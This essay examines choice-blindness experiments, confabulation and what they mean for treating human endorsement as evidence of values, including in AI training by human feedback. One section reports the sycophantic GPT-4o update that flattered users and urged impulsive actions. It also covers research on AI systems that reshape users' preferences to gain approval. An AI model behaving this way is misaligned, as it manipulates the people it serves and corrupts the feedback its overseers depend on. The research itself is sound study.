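# Choice blindness and latent persuasion as evidence that endorsement can be manufactured

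## Endorsement and why it is used as evidence of what people value

An endorsement is a person's sincere statement that they stand by an opinion, a choice or a text. Pollsters collect endorsements, hospitals ask for them on consent forms, and AI companies use them in part to train and judge their systems. They do so largely on the assumption that what people stand by is a fair guide to what they value. Experiments by psychologists and computer scientists have cast some doubt on that assumption.

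In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people walking through a park in Sweden to fill in a paper survey of moral opinions. One statement said that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting international crime and terrorism. Moments after participants rated the statements, the researcher asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a conjuring trick with the paper had changed "forbidden" to "permitted" but left the ratings in place, so participants who had agreed with the original statement now appeared to favour the surveillance. Many of them read the altered statement aloud, noticed nothing wrong and explained why they supported the surveillance.

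### Endorsement and its neighbours

An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue, such as how strongly they support or oppose the surveillance. Experimenters can't observe attitudes directly, so they ask for a rating on an agreement scale (in the Swedish survey, from 1 for "completely disagree" to 9 for "completely agree") and use it as a measure of the attitude. A person can have an attitude without expressing it, or express one they don't have, for example out of politeness to the interviewer or by marking the wrong end of the scale by mistake.

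Believing that one holds an attitude is different again, because the belief is about oneself and can be false. People may form it partly by looking at a record of their answers. *Depolarizing American voters*, a 2020 report on similar experiments with political opinions, suggests that participants who see an altered answer reason, roughly and probably unconsciously, that they filled in the form themselves, so either the answer is what they think or they made several large mistakes. Someone who trusts themselves to fill in a simple form will conclude that it is what they think.

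Endorsement is closest to that belief. To endorse the surveillance sincerely, the participant has to think they favour it and say so, but they need not have favoured it five minutes earlier. Whether they favour it now is harder to settle, since reading the sentence aloud and defending it may have changed their mind. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that anyone who misses the swap had no real attitude to begin with. Their survey covered some of the most visible moral disputes in Swedish public life, and that conclusion would mean that about half the population had no articulated view of them.

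Reflective endorsement is the endorsement a person gives after considering the reasons for and against. People who worry about manipulation tend to prefer this stricter standard because they think a nudge that works on a distracted person will wear off once the person thinks. The participant in the park doesn't clearly meet it. They gave reasons, which looks like reflection, but a person can produce reasons for one side on request without having weighed both.

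### Why a person's own word counts

When someone says what they think about surveillance, people don't ordinarily ask for proof. The 2018 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists the "special authority or presumption of truth" of what people say about their own mental states among the features that may set self-knowledge apart. The current version gives two features that would help explain this authority. Self-knowledge seems especially secure, and people sometimes reach it by a method that nobody else can use for them. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes the authority in terms of the deference that others owe, and tend to give, to someone reporting their own current mental states.

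The word "current" is important in that definition. The deference covers "I am in favour of this". It doesn't obviously extend to "this is what I answered earlier", which is a claim about the past, or to "I am in favour because it will stop terrorists", which is a claim about causes. So a participant's word could be reliable about what they favour now and still mislead anyone who wants to know what they thought when they first answered.

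Institutions rely on the same deference. A surgeon operates because the patient agreed, and voters mark a ballot without having to give reasons. But consent and votes are more than evidence of what people value. The patient's agreement makes the operation permissible, and the vote counts, even if the person has misjudged what they care about. A survey answer has no such additional role, so it is worth collecting only if readers can learn something about the respondent from it.

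Researchers have long known that endorsement is limited evidence of what people value. According to Hall and colleagues, psychologists keep finding that what people say often fails to predict what they do, and economists have often dismissed stated preferences entirely in favour of what people choose in markets. Researchers usually respond by also asking how certain respondents are, or how important the issue is to them. This improves prediction somewhat, but it also relies on respondents to judge themselves accurately.

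### How AI developers use approval

Chatbot developers use approval as a training signal. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect people's choices between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

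Many of the choices come from paid workers who hold a conversation with the model and pick between two candidate replies. Some early projects had workers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, then reduced each rating to which reply was preferred. Consumer apps also collect approval by showing users two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. To win a comparison, a reply only has to look better than the alternative, even if it is incorrect. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to Lambert, no openly released model as of 2026 comes with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

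Developers no longer train AI models on human approval alone. They also reward answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and use AI-generated judgments and training data built from written principles. But in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe human feedback as still central to the later stages of training. They add that most preference datasets record what people like in the short term.

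Approval also helps decide which models reach the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use it. In April 2025 the company tested an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, in this way. The update had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Within days the company was withdrawing it because it had become sycophantic and flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much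 on short-term feedback.

The episode shows that users approved of flattery that the company later thought was not good for them. It doesn't show that the flattery changed what anyone valued, since the test users may simply have enjoyed it.

A more demanding standard uses hypothetical approval, which nobody actually gives. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It counts reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be content never to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. The document defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what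 was happening. If Claude expects the person to be upset on learning of its influence, the document treats that as a warning sign of manipulation.

The tests for deception and manipulation are based on the person finding out what happened, while the test for reliance, as worded, requires only that the person think it over. The participant in the park could think over the surveillance question for an hour without ever suspecting the sheet of paper.

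### When the system shapes its judges

People's approval is a useful check on a system only if the system did not help produce it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses the influence that led her to do so, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

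In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially doesn't want to see them, and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. Three exposures therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and over any run longer than two steps, a system that maximises the total of Bob's scores will convert him. Every score Bob gives is his honest opinion at the time.

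Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule would keep feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist, and it would hinder changes of mind that people later welcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that looks undesirable or was so cautious that, in many settings, the only acceptable action was to do nothing.

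These toy models show that a system can have an incentive to shape the people who judge it, but not how much this happens in practice. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to screen more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Claude for signs that an exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when the user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, but the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret, which nearly guarantees low ratings.

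We would expect that pattern if people approve of influence they don't notice and complain about influence they do, but it falls short of proof. The ratings apply to whole conversations, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who press the button may not be typical. Training also doesn't necessarily reproduce all the bias in the ratings. When the researchers tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts, selecting the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of problematic replies much.

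Paid raters are not obviously safer. The open questions Lambert lists for the field include whether repeatedly labelling responses changes the labeller's own preferences, and whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies, since a judge may prefer a reply because it agrees with them.

### The inference

The reasoning behind all these uses of endorsement has three steps:

1. The person endorses X.
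2. People mostly endorse what they value.
3. So the person probably values X.

Inferring what people value from what they endorse is not very useful unless "value" means more than a passing liking. Sharma and colleagues use the word for deeper guiding principles that hold across situations and shape how a person judges them. A single rating of e-mail surveillance is at best one sign of such a principle, perhaps a concern for privacy.

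The argument is probabilistic, so scattered exceptions don't undermine it. People misread questions, get bored and tick the wrong box, but if their errors fall in all directions, a large sample will mostly cancel them out. An influence that pushes many people the same way does not cancel out, and collecting more endorsements only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The concern is therefore with the second step of the argument. It could hold in everyday life but fail wherever an influence produced the endorsement and could just as easily have produced the opposite one. Such endorsement is *manufactured*, even if the person means it sincerely.

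Two kinds of experiment challenge the second step in this way. In choice-blindness experiments, such as the one in the Swedish park, researchers secretly alter a person's answer and see whether the person accepts the altered answer and defends it as their own. In co-writing experiments, people write about a disputed issue while an AI model suggests text that favours one side, and researchers then ask the writers for their own views.

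## Choice blindness: accepting a moral or political answer one never gave

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues first described choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's answer or choice has been swapped, in 2005. In their experiment, the experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In some rounds, the participant received the face they had turned down. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes how the swap worked. Each photograph had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face, and the experimenter slid over the hidden card while his sleeve covered the original.

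When shown the picture they had rejected as if it were their choice, most people explained why they had preferred it. Hall (2010) reports in *Magic at the Marketplace* that participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study, gives slightly different figures for the same experiment. Each participant made 15 choices, three of them with a swap, and 87% of the swaps passed without comment at the time. By the end of the experiment, 70% had still gone unnoticed. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants whether they would notice such a swap, and almost all said yes.

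Researchers have since found the effect with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, voices and financial decisions. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians picked people out of line-ups and then had to justify a selection they hadn't made. At the time, 68.3% said nothing about the change, and 39.8% still hadn't noticed it by the final questionnaire. The effect has limits, as children choosing between branded chocolates caught 80% of the swaps.

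In 2006 the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. They suggested that moral decisions would be a better test because people should be harder to fool about them.

### The self-transforming survey

Hall and colleagues designed their 2012 survey of moral opinions, the one with the statement about e-mail surveillance, as an answer to that objection. They needed a way to alter a written answer while the form stayed in the participant's hands, and they adapted an old stage-magic routine:

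1. A clipboard holds a two-page questionnaire. A slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, carries some of the statements that the participant will rate. Underneath the slip, on the page itself, are the same statements with their meaning reversed.
2. The participant rates the statements on the first page and folds it over the back of the clipboard to reach the second.
3. A patch of stronger glue on the back of the clipboard catches the slip.
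4. The participant rates the second page and turns back to the first. The slip stays behind, so the reversed statements now stand beside the participant's own ratings.

The experimenter then asked the participant to read three of the first-page statements aloud and discuss the ratings. Two of the three were manipulated trials, in which the experimenter had secretly altered the answer before showing it back. After each statement, the experimenter summed up the position ("so you do agree that...") to make sure the participant understood what the rating now meant.

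The 160 participants were aged 17 to 69. Eighty-one rated 12 general moral principles, for example, that an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The other 79 rated 12 current issues, including Israel's use of violence against Hamas, buying sex where it is legal, and hiding immigrants whom the Swedish government had decided to deport. All used the 9-point agreement scale. The researchers expected people to miss more reversals of principles than of views on current issues, because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions.

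The researchers counted a manipulated trial as corrected if the participant showed any sign of noticing after reading the statement, such as changing the rating or saying they must have misunderstood the question the first time, or if the participant later claimed to have noticed. In the debriefing, they asked what the participant had thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed strange, and finally, after demonstrating the trick, whether the participant had suspected anything like it. Anyone who said yes had to point out the altered statements. The researchers counted all other manipulated trials as accepted. Their count of people who noticed is probably too high, since someone who has just argued against their own opinion has a reason to claim they felt something was wrong.

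The researchers dropped 36 of the 320 manipulated trials because the participant had marked the midpoint, where a reversal changes nothing, and another 13 because the trick had failed. Participants corrected 47.2% of the rest and accepted 52.8%. For principles, they corrected 33.8% on the spot and 10.6% in the debriefing. For current issues, they corrected 48.6% on the spot and 1.4% in the debriefing. The paper's table gives the 10.6% figure, but its text gives 8%. The table's bottom row is also inconsistent, since its 41.3% and 4.4% do not add up to 47.2%, but 47.2% agrees with the totals for the two conditions. In later papers, the same group reports that participants accepted about 60%, which is roughly the rate if only on-the-spot corrections are counted.

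Each participant faced two reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. The answers they accepted were not especially mild. They averaged 2.8 or 7.2 on the 1-to-9 scale, so a reversal moved an answer 4.4 points on average, out of a possible eight. Even when participants had marked 1 or 9, the strongest answers, they left 31.4% of the reversals uncorrected. The researchers had expected a difference between principles and issues, but found none once they counted all corrections.

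Almost nobody suspected a trick. People who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

### Political opinions before elections

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick on voters in Malmö and Lund late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a 100-millimetre line that ran from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservative coalition. They then rated 12 statements on issues that divided the two sides, such as whether to raise the tax on petrol. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a duplicate set of answers that favoured the other side and hid it under a notebook. On taking the form back, the experimenter stuck the duplicate over the original answers, which changed the ratings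 but not the wording of the statements.

The experimenters did this to 113 voters and left the answers of another 47 unchanged. They altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked for reasons for about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of those, and only one person suspected that anyone had tampered with the form. The experimenter then laid a coloured transparency over the sheet and counted with the participant how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants the count favoured the side they had not supported, and every one of them accepted it as their own. Hall and colleagues recognise that anyone who has accepted the individual answers can hardly dispute the sum, which makes this result less surprising.

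The researchers then asked again how participants intended to vote. Intentions had moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score, compared with 1.7 in the group whose answers had not been altered. One in ten participants had switched coalitions, and a further 19% had gone from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The paper's headline claim is that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, whereas polls counted only 10% or so as open to a swing. But the 48% includes 12% who were undecided throughout and 6% who started undecided and ended with a preference. The remaining 29% or so gave up a preference they had stated minutes earlier. That is still a large effect, but the study measured what people marked on a form just after seeing the score, not how they later voted.

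In Argentina, people accepted altered answers about as readily as in Sweden but didn't change their vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments run before the country's 2015 presidential election. In the first, trained magicians repeated the Swedish procedure with 56 people in Buenos Aires. Participants caught 40% of the altered answers they discussed, and 48 of the 56 accepted at least one. Nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other. In the debriefing, people mainly spoke of strong feelings against the other party or explained, in roundabout ways, why the questions hadn't captured their real beliefs.

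The second Argentine experiment ran online, and 3,106 people completed it. The site showed each person four of their 12 answers again, one at a time, and asked how confident they were in each and whether they would like to change it. For most participants, the site had moved two of the four answers slightly past the midpoint to the opposite side. Participants kept 55% of these altered answers. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, so a small part of what researchers count as correction is probably ordinary second thoughts or carelessness. At the end, the site told everyone in the altered group that an algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

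*Depolarizing American voters* covers two experiments from the weeks before the 2016 presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 leadership traits, such as "trustworthy" and "experienced", by marking a line between their pictures. The experimenters then moved polarised answers towards the middle, a smaller change than switching them to the opposite view. In New York, 69 people did this in person and corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. Most then explained why they were so open-minded, but their ratings of each candidate's overall competence did not differ from the control group's.

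When the researchers repeated the experiment online with 405 people, the correction rate rose to 41%. Clinton and Trump supporters corrected an average of 2.3 and 2.4 of their five altered answers, respectively. But 154 people caught none of the alterations and 71 caught all five, whereas only about 29 and five people would have done so if everyone had had the same 41% chance of catching each one. Some of the 154 may have clicked through without looking properly, in which case we can infer little about their political opinions from their failure to correct the answers.

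The split is much weaker in an experiment that Strandberg ran in Sweden, in which 118 people answered questions on a tablet and then explained their answers to an experimenter. The software moved three of each person's answers to a random point on the opposite side of the scale, which could turn 99% agreement into 1%. Participants corrected 58.4% of the altered answers. Fifteen people accepted all three and 27 corrected all three. If every altered answer had the same chance of being corrected, the expected numbers would be about eight and 23.

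| Experiment | People with altered answers | What changed | Altered answers corrected | Effect on an overall choice or rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral survey, Sweden (Hall and colleagues) | 160 | Statement reversed | 47% | Not measured |
| Voters, Sweden (Hall and colleagues) | 113 | Rating moved to the other side | 22% | Large shift in voting intention |
| Buenos Aires, in person (Rieznik and colleagues) | 56 | Rating moved to the other side | 40% | No switches between candidates |
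| Argentina, online (Rieznik and colleagues) | 2,472 | Rating moved just past the midpoint | 45% | No clear effect |
| New York, in person (*Depolarizing American voters*) | 69 | Rating moved towards the middle | 12% | No clear effect |
| United States, online (*Depolarizing American voters*) | 405 | Rating moved to the middle | 41% | No clear effect |
| Tablet survey, Sweden (Strandberg) | 118 | Rating moved to a random point on the other side | 58% | Not measured |

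The experiments differ too much to draw firm conclusions from the exact rates. But people accepted a large share of altered answers in three countries, on paper and on screens, and when tested by a research group that had no part in the original work. The evidence for the shift in voting intentions is much weaker, since the Argentine researchers looked for it twice and didn't find it.

### Did people notice and keep quiet?

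If participants noticed that an answer was not the one they had given and defended it anyway, their endorsement was insincere, and these experiments show only that people go along with researchers.

Hall and colleagues tried to rule out politeness, the obvious motive for accepting a reversed answer, by telling participants in the moral survey that the researchers had no political agenda, would not argue and were in no hurry. Participants could also object without accusing the experimenter, since they could say they had ticked the wrong box. The researchers report that people who had accepted a reversal seemed genuinely surprised and curious when they learned of it. Strandberg used a questionnaire to measure how much his participants valued consistency, which in other research predicts who gives way to social pressure. It did not predict who accepted altered answers, but with only 118 participants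 he could easily have missed a modest effect.

The Argentine website provides better evidence because there was no experimenter to offend. The site asked outright whether people wanted to change each answer, and they still kept more than half of the altered ones. However, the Americans corrected far more answers online than face to face, as one would expect if politeness had held some of them back in New York. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests other reasons for the gap. Websites, unlike paper forms, can malfunction, the online instructions told people to recheck their answers, and the election was closer. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so politeness could account for part of the difference.

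A team at the University of Tübingen raised a broader version of the objection in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They suspected that participants often detect a swap but, for whatever reason, don't report it. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a competition. They had to explain 16 of their choices, and in eight of those cases the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected. An eye-tracker recorded their pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise.

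Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly marked 84.5% of the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs, with few false alarms. Only 7% of swaps drew neither an objection nor a mark on the sheet. The ten people who never objected during the experiment recognised the swaps afterwards as well as everyone else did, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Even before the explanation, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the switched pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped photographs they didn't object to.

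The team concluded that people mostly notice the swaps but hesitate to report them. That seems largely right for their own experiment, but it's less clear how far it applies to the moral survey. Half of the choices that the Tübingen participants explained were swaps. Only ten participants objected to the first one, and they objected more often as the experiment went on, as people would if they were gradually working out what was happening. The memory test also has a weakness, because it came after the explanation and showed both pictures. Someone who had noticed nothing at the time could have marked a pair correctly by remembering which photograph they had explained and seeing that they preferred the other.

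The pupil measurements don't have that problem, but a person's pupils might respond to a mismatch the person isn't aware of. Rieznik and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, which they call unconscious detection, for a similar pattern in the data from their website. Of the 816 people who kept both altered answers, 60% were less confident in those two than in the two unaltered ones. Among answers at about the same place on the scale, average confidence was 74 out of 100 for altered answers that people kept and 80 for unaltered ones. Some people may instead have vaguely sensed that something was off and expressed it through their confidence ratings.

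If silent detection had been as common in the moral survey as it was in Tübingen, many more people should have reported it in the debriefing. The researchers asked three times, and admitting to a suspicion is much less embarrassing than admitting to having defended the wrong side. Yet participants made late corrections on only 10.6% of manipulated trials for principles and 1.4% for issues. So some accepted answers in these experiments were probably never sincere endorsements, but in the moral survey they look like a minority. A recognition test or pupil measurements with moral statements would settle this better than debriefing interviews.

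### Trusting the form over one's memory

Misreading is a simpler explanation, but it doesn't fit what participants went on to say, since most of their arguments supported the reversed statement. A participant who expects to see "forbidden" might read it even where the page now has "permitted", but they would then defend their original view. The experimenters also guarded against misreading by having participants read the statement aloud and by restating the position to them.

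Alternatively, participants may see that the answer looks odd and assume they misread the question the first time. Many clearly do, but most of those who say so then change the answer, and the researchers count the trial as corrected. Strandberg sorted the reasons people gave for their corrections in the tablet survey. They said they had misunderstood the question or the scale in 36.8% of cases, blamed the equipment in 33.9%, and said they had changed their minds in 29.2%. So in about two-thirds of cases, even people who rejected the altered answer still believed they had given it.

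That leaves participants who feel a moment's doubt and decide that the form must be right. This would be sensible, since few people have had their answers on a paper questionnaire secretly changed. If this is what happens, people should object more when they have less reason to trust the record. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), by a team that includes Jérôme Sackur and Gabriel Reyes, tests this in three experiments. The researchers gave participants signs that the experimenter was competent or incompetent, either before or during a standard choice-blindness task. The less reliable the experimenter appeared, the more often participants reported that the item in front of them was not the one they had chosen.

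Advocates of silent detection can explain this result too, because it is easier to speak up when the person in charge seems likely to have made a mistake. On either reading, acceptance depends heavily on the setting, so the 52.8% from the park in Sweden is not a fixed measure of how pliable moral opinions are. But the readings differ on endorsement, because someone who notices the swap and plays along doesn't stand by the answer, while someone who trusts the form does. That trust explains the endorsement but doesn't make it less sincere.

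### Weak attitudes, and who corrects

Perhaps participants accepted only answers they had never cared much about. People do answer survey questions on matters they have hardly thought about, and it is not very puzzling if they defend a different answer a few minutes later.

The best evidence for this view is that people correct alterations to their extreme answers more often than to their mild ones. Hall and colleagues found this for both principles and issues. On the Argentine website, people caught about a quarter of the alterations when they had originally agreed or disagreed only weakly, and the rate rose by more than 40 percentage points as their answers became more extreme. They also caught more alterations on subjects central to their politics. Government supporters were better at catching changes to their answers on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition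 supporters were better at catching changes on corruption.

Hall and colleagues point out that reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4, so people may notice changes to extreme answers more because those answers move further. Strandberg could separate the effect of extremity from that of distance moved because his software put the altered answer at a random distance past the midpoint. The extremity of the original answer had a large effect on correction, while the altered answer's distance past the midpoint had a smaller and uncertain effect. The strength of the original answer therefore seems to matter in its own right.

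Holding a view strongly doesn't protect people very well against choice blindness. In the street experiment by Rieznik and colleagues, the predicted detection rate rose from 14% for the weakest answers to only 40% for the strongest, so they overstate their results when they conclude that it is almost impossible to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement. In the Swedish moral survey, people missed nearly a third of reversals at the very ends of the scale.

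Other signs of a firm opinion do little to predict who will make corrections. In the moral survey, participants who said their moral opinions were strong corrected no more than the rest. In the Swedish voter study, neither political engagement nor certainty about one's political views made a difference. Strandberg asked participants about each issue separately, including how important it was to them and how certain they were of their view, but these answers added almost nothing once he accounted for how extreme the rating was. A taste for effortful thinking and an interest in politics didn't help him predict who would correct either.

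On the Argentine website, people caught about 85% of alterations when their confidence was low and about 5% when it was high. But the site asked about confidence after altering the answer, so low confidence is more likely a result of noticing something than a trait that helps people notice.

Political activity helped in one case, the moral survey, where self-described politically active participants who rated current issues caught more reversals on the spot than those who rated principles. Later studies found no clear advantage for the politically active. In another experiment that Strandberg describes, people corrected more altered answers if they scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. He leaves open whether careful thinkers hold steadier opinions or just remember better where they put their mark.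 Participants in that experiment also corrected more when they had to explain their answers (54.5%) than when they only had to read them out (44.6%).

Weak attitudes therefore explain part of choice blindness, probably more for mild answers than for strong ones. They can explain all of it only if a great many people give extreme answers on issues they have no real view about. In that case, asking people how much they care about an issue doesn't reveal whether they have a real view on it.

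### Unreal attitudes or meaningless scales

Hall and colleagues see a dilemma here. One option is to use choice blindness as a test, counting an attitude as real only if the person notices when someone reverses it. But they are reluctant to dismiss the moral views of so many Swedes, and they point out that most surveys ask about much less interesting topics, such as nasal decongestants, where even more attitudes would presumably fail the test.

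The other option, saying that participants had real attitudes which their ratings failed to capture, would make much of survey research meaningless too. The survey was an ordinary one, and researchers routinely draw conclusions from differences far smaller than 4.4 points on a 9-point scale. Participants would also have to be persuaded that the altered ratings were wrong, and many had just argued for them with apparent conviction.

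Both options seem to rest on the doubtful assumption that people who have a real attitude will notice whenever they read something that contradicts it. Strandberg draws on self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Bem, people whose inner cues are weak or ambiguous work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what they have done. Whether someone accepts an altered answer would then depend on whether the evidence on the page outweighs their memory and feelings about the issue. This would explain why people are somewhat less likely to accept changes to extreme answers, and why they object more when the experimenter seems unreliable.

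The tablet survey gives some support to the idea that people can hold real political attitudes and still accept altered answers. When participants corrected an altered answer, their new mark was an average of 9.4 points from their original one on a 100-point scale, so they evidently had a fairly stable view. Of the 118 participants, 76 corrected some alterations and accepted others, which makes it hard to divide people into those who have political attitudes and those who don't.

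The theory's weakness is that it can accommodate almost any result. If a participant corrects the answer, the inner evidence must have been strong, and if the participant accepts it, the evidence must have been weak. To test the theory, researchers need a separate measure of the evidence's strength, but apart from how extreme the rating was, the obvious candidates have mostly failed to predict correction. Hall and colleagues suggest using the swap itself to measure how firmly someone holds an opinion. Researchers would then have to find out whether people act more consistently on the opinions they correct after a swap than on those they don't.

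## Confabulation: arguing for the swapped answer, and what remains a week later

Doctors have mostly used "confabulation" for patients with brain damage or psychiatric disorders who fill gaps in their memory with invented stories and believe them. Strandberg cites a 1904 description of it as unintentional lying. Healthy people also confabulate when they sincerely explain an answer or choice with reasons that cannot have produced it.

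*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the classic case that confabulation is common. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

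Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than remembering how they decided. The weave of a stocking seems a plausible reason for choosing it, but its place on the table doesn't. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her. The researchers had varied five details in the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected their ratings, and people who had never seen the file guessed what the effects would be.

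The guesses closely matched the women's own reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence, but the women's reports had almost no relation to what affected ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. People can therefore give the right reason for a judgment without having observed themselves making it, because they know how such judgments usually go.

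Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which people changed their opinions without noticing. High-school students discussed the busing of pupils to integrate schools with a well-prepared student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued against their view. Most of those who had supported busing then opposed it. When the researchers asked for their original opinions, they recalled, on average, having opposed it all along, even though they knew the researchers could check.

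### Why a swap is stronger evidence

The stocking study shows that position affected choices overall, but not that it decided any particular shopper's choice. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Decades later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental research programme had continued this work, and they used choice blindness to resume it.

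Swapping an answer lets researchers tell that an individual's explanation is wrong. If someone marked "forbidden" for e-mail surveillance and later says they marked "permitted" to stop terrorists, their explanation must be wrong because they never marked "permitted".

This proves only that the person's claim about their earlier answer is false. They may well have thought about terrorism when filling in the form and decided that privacy mattered more, and they may find the argument about terrorism convincing now.

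A swap doesn't prove that people make up their explanations of unaltered answers. Johansson and colleagues suspected that people often do, partly because they compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices of faces and found no significant differences in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. But explanations can sound alike and still have different origins, so the similarity mainly shows that a listener can't pick out the confabulated ones.

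### What people said in defence of the altered answer

Participants who accept a reversal might drift back towards their original view once they start talking. Hall and colleagues checked for this in their 2012 moral survey by giving three independent raters transcripts of the explanations, with the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of the rating removed. The raters, who didn't know the participants' original positions, judged on the 9-point scale how strongly each speaker agreed or disagreed with the statement.

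The researchers counted an explanation as supporting one side only if all three raters placed it there. By this standard, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the reverse of their original view at least once. Since 69% had accepted at least one reversal, most people who accepted one also defended it clearly. Explanations of unaltered answers mostly supported the original view.

The raters' scores for argument strength also correlated with participants' own ratings on the form, at 0.71 for accepted reversals and 0.59 for unaltered answers. Participants may have inferred from the form how strongly they felt. But only the statements had changed, not the ratings, so they may equally have remembered feeling strongly about the issue and forgotten which side they were on.

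In one example from Strandberg's tablet survey, a woman rated her agreement that Sweden should bring back a tax on the rich at 93%, and the software changed her answer to 15%. She then explained that people shouldn't be punished for earning more, since they had often studied hard and invested a lot to get there, and that people with more money might be willing to share it in other ways. Nothing in her explanation suggests that she had supported the tax minutes earlier.

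In the other, less clear-cut example, a man had agreed, at 85%, that downloading copyrighted material for personal use should be legal, and the software changed his answer to 10%. He said it was perhaps strange for him to be against it, since he downloaded things all the time, but that it felt wrong when he thought of the people who lost income. He ended by saying he felt very split. The altered answer may merely have prompted him to voice reasons he already half believed.

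### Minutes later and a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such arguments still affect people's attitudes after they leave the room. They ran one experiment with 140 people recruited on the Lund University campus, then repeated the procedure with a second group of 232. In both, they measured participants' attitudes twice more before telling them about the trick.

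Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, including one about moving control of schools from local municipalities to the state. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved across the midpoint, to between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85 on the 100-point scale. One randomly assigned group only acknowledged each answer, by reading the statement aloud and saying where their mark was and what it meant. The other group also had to explain why they held that view. Participants in both groups could press a button to change an answer.

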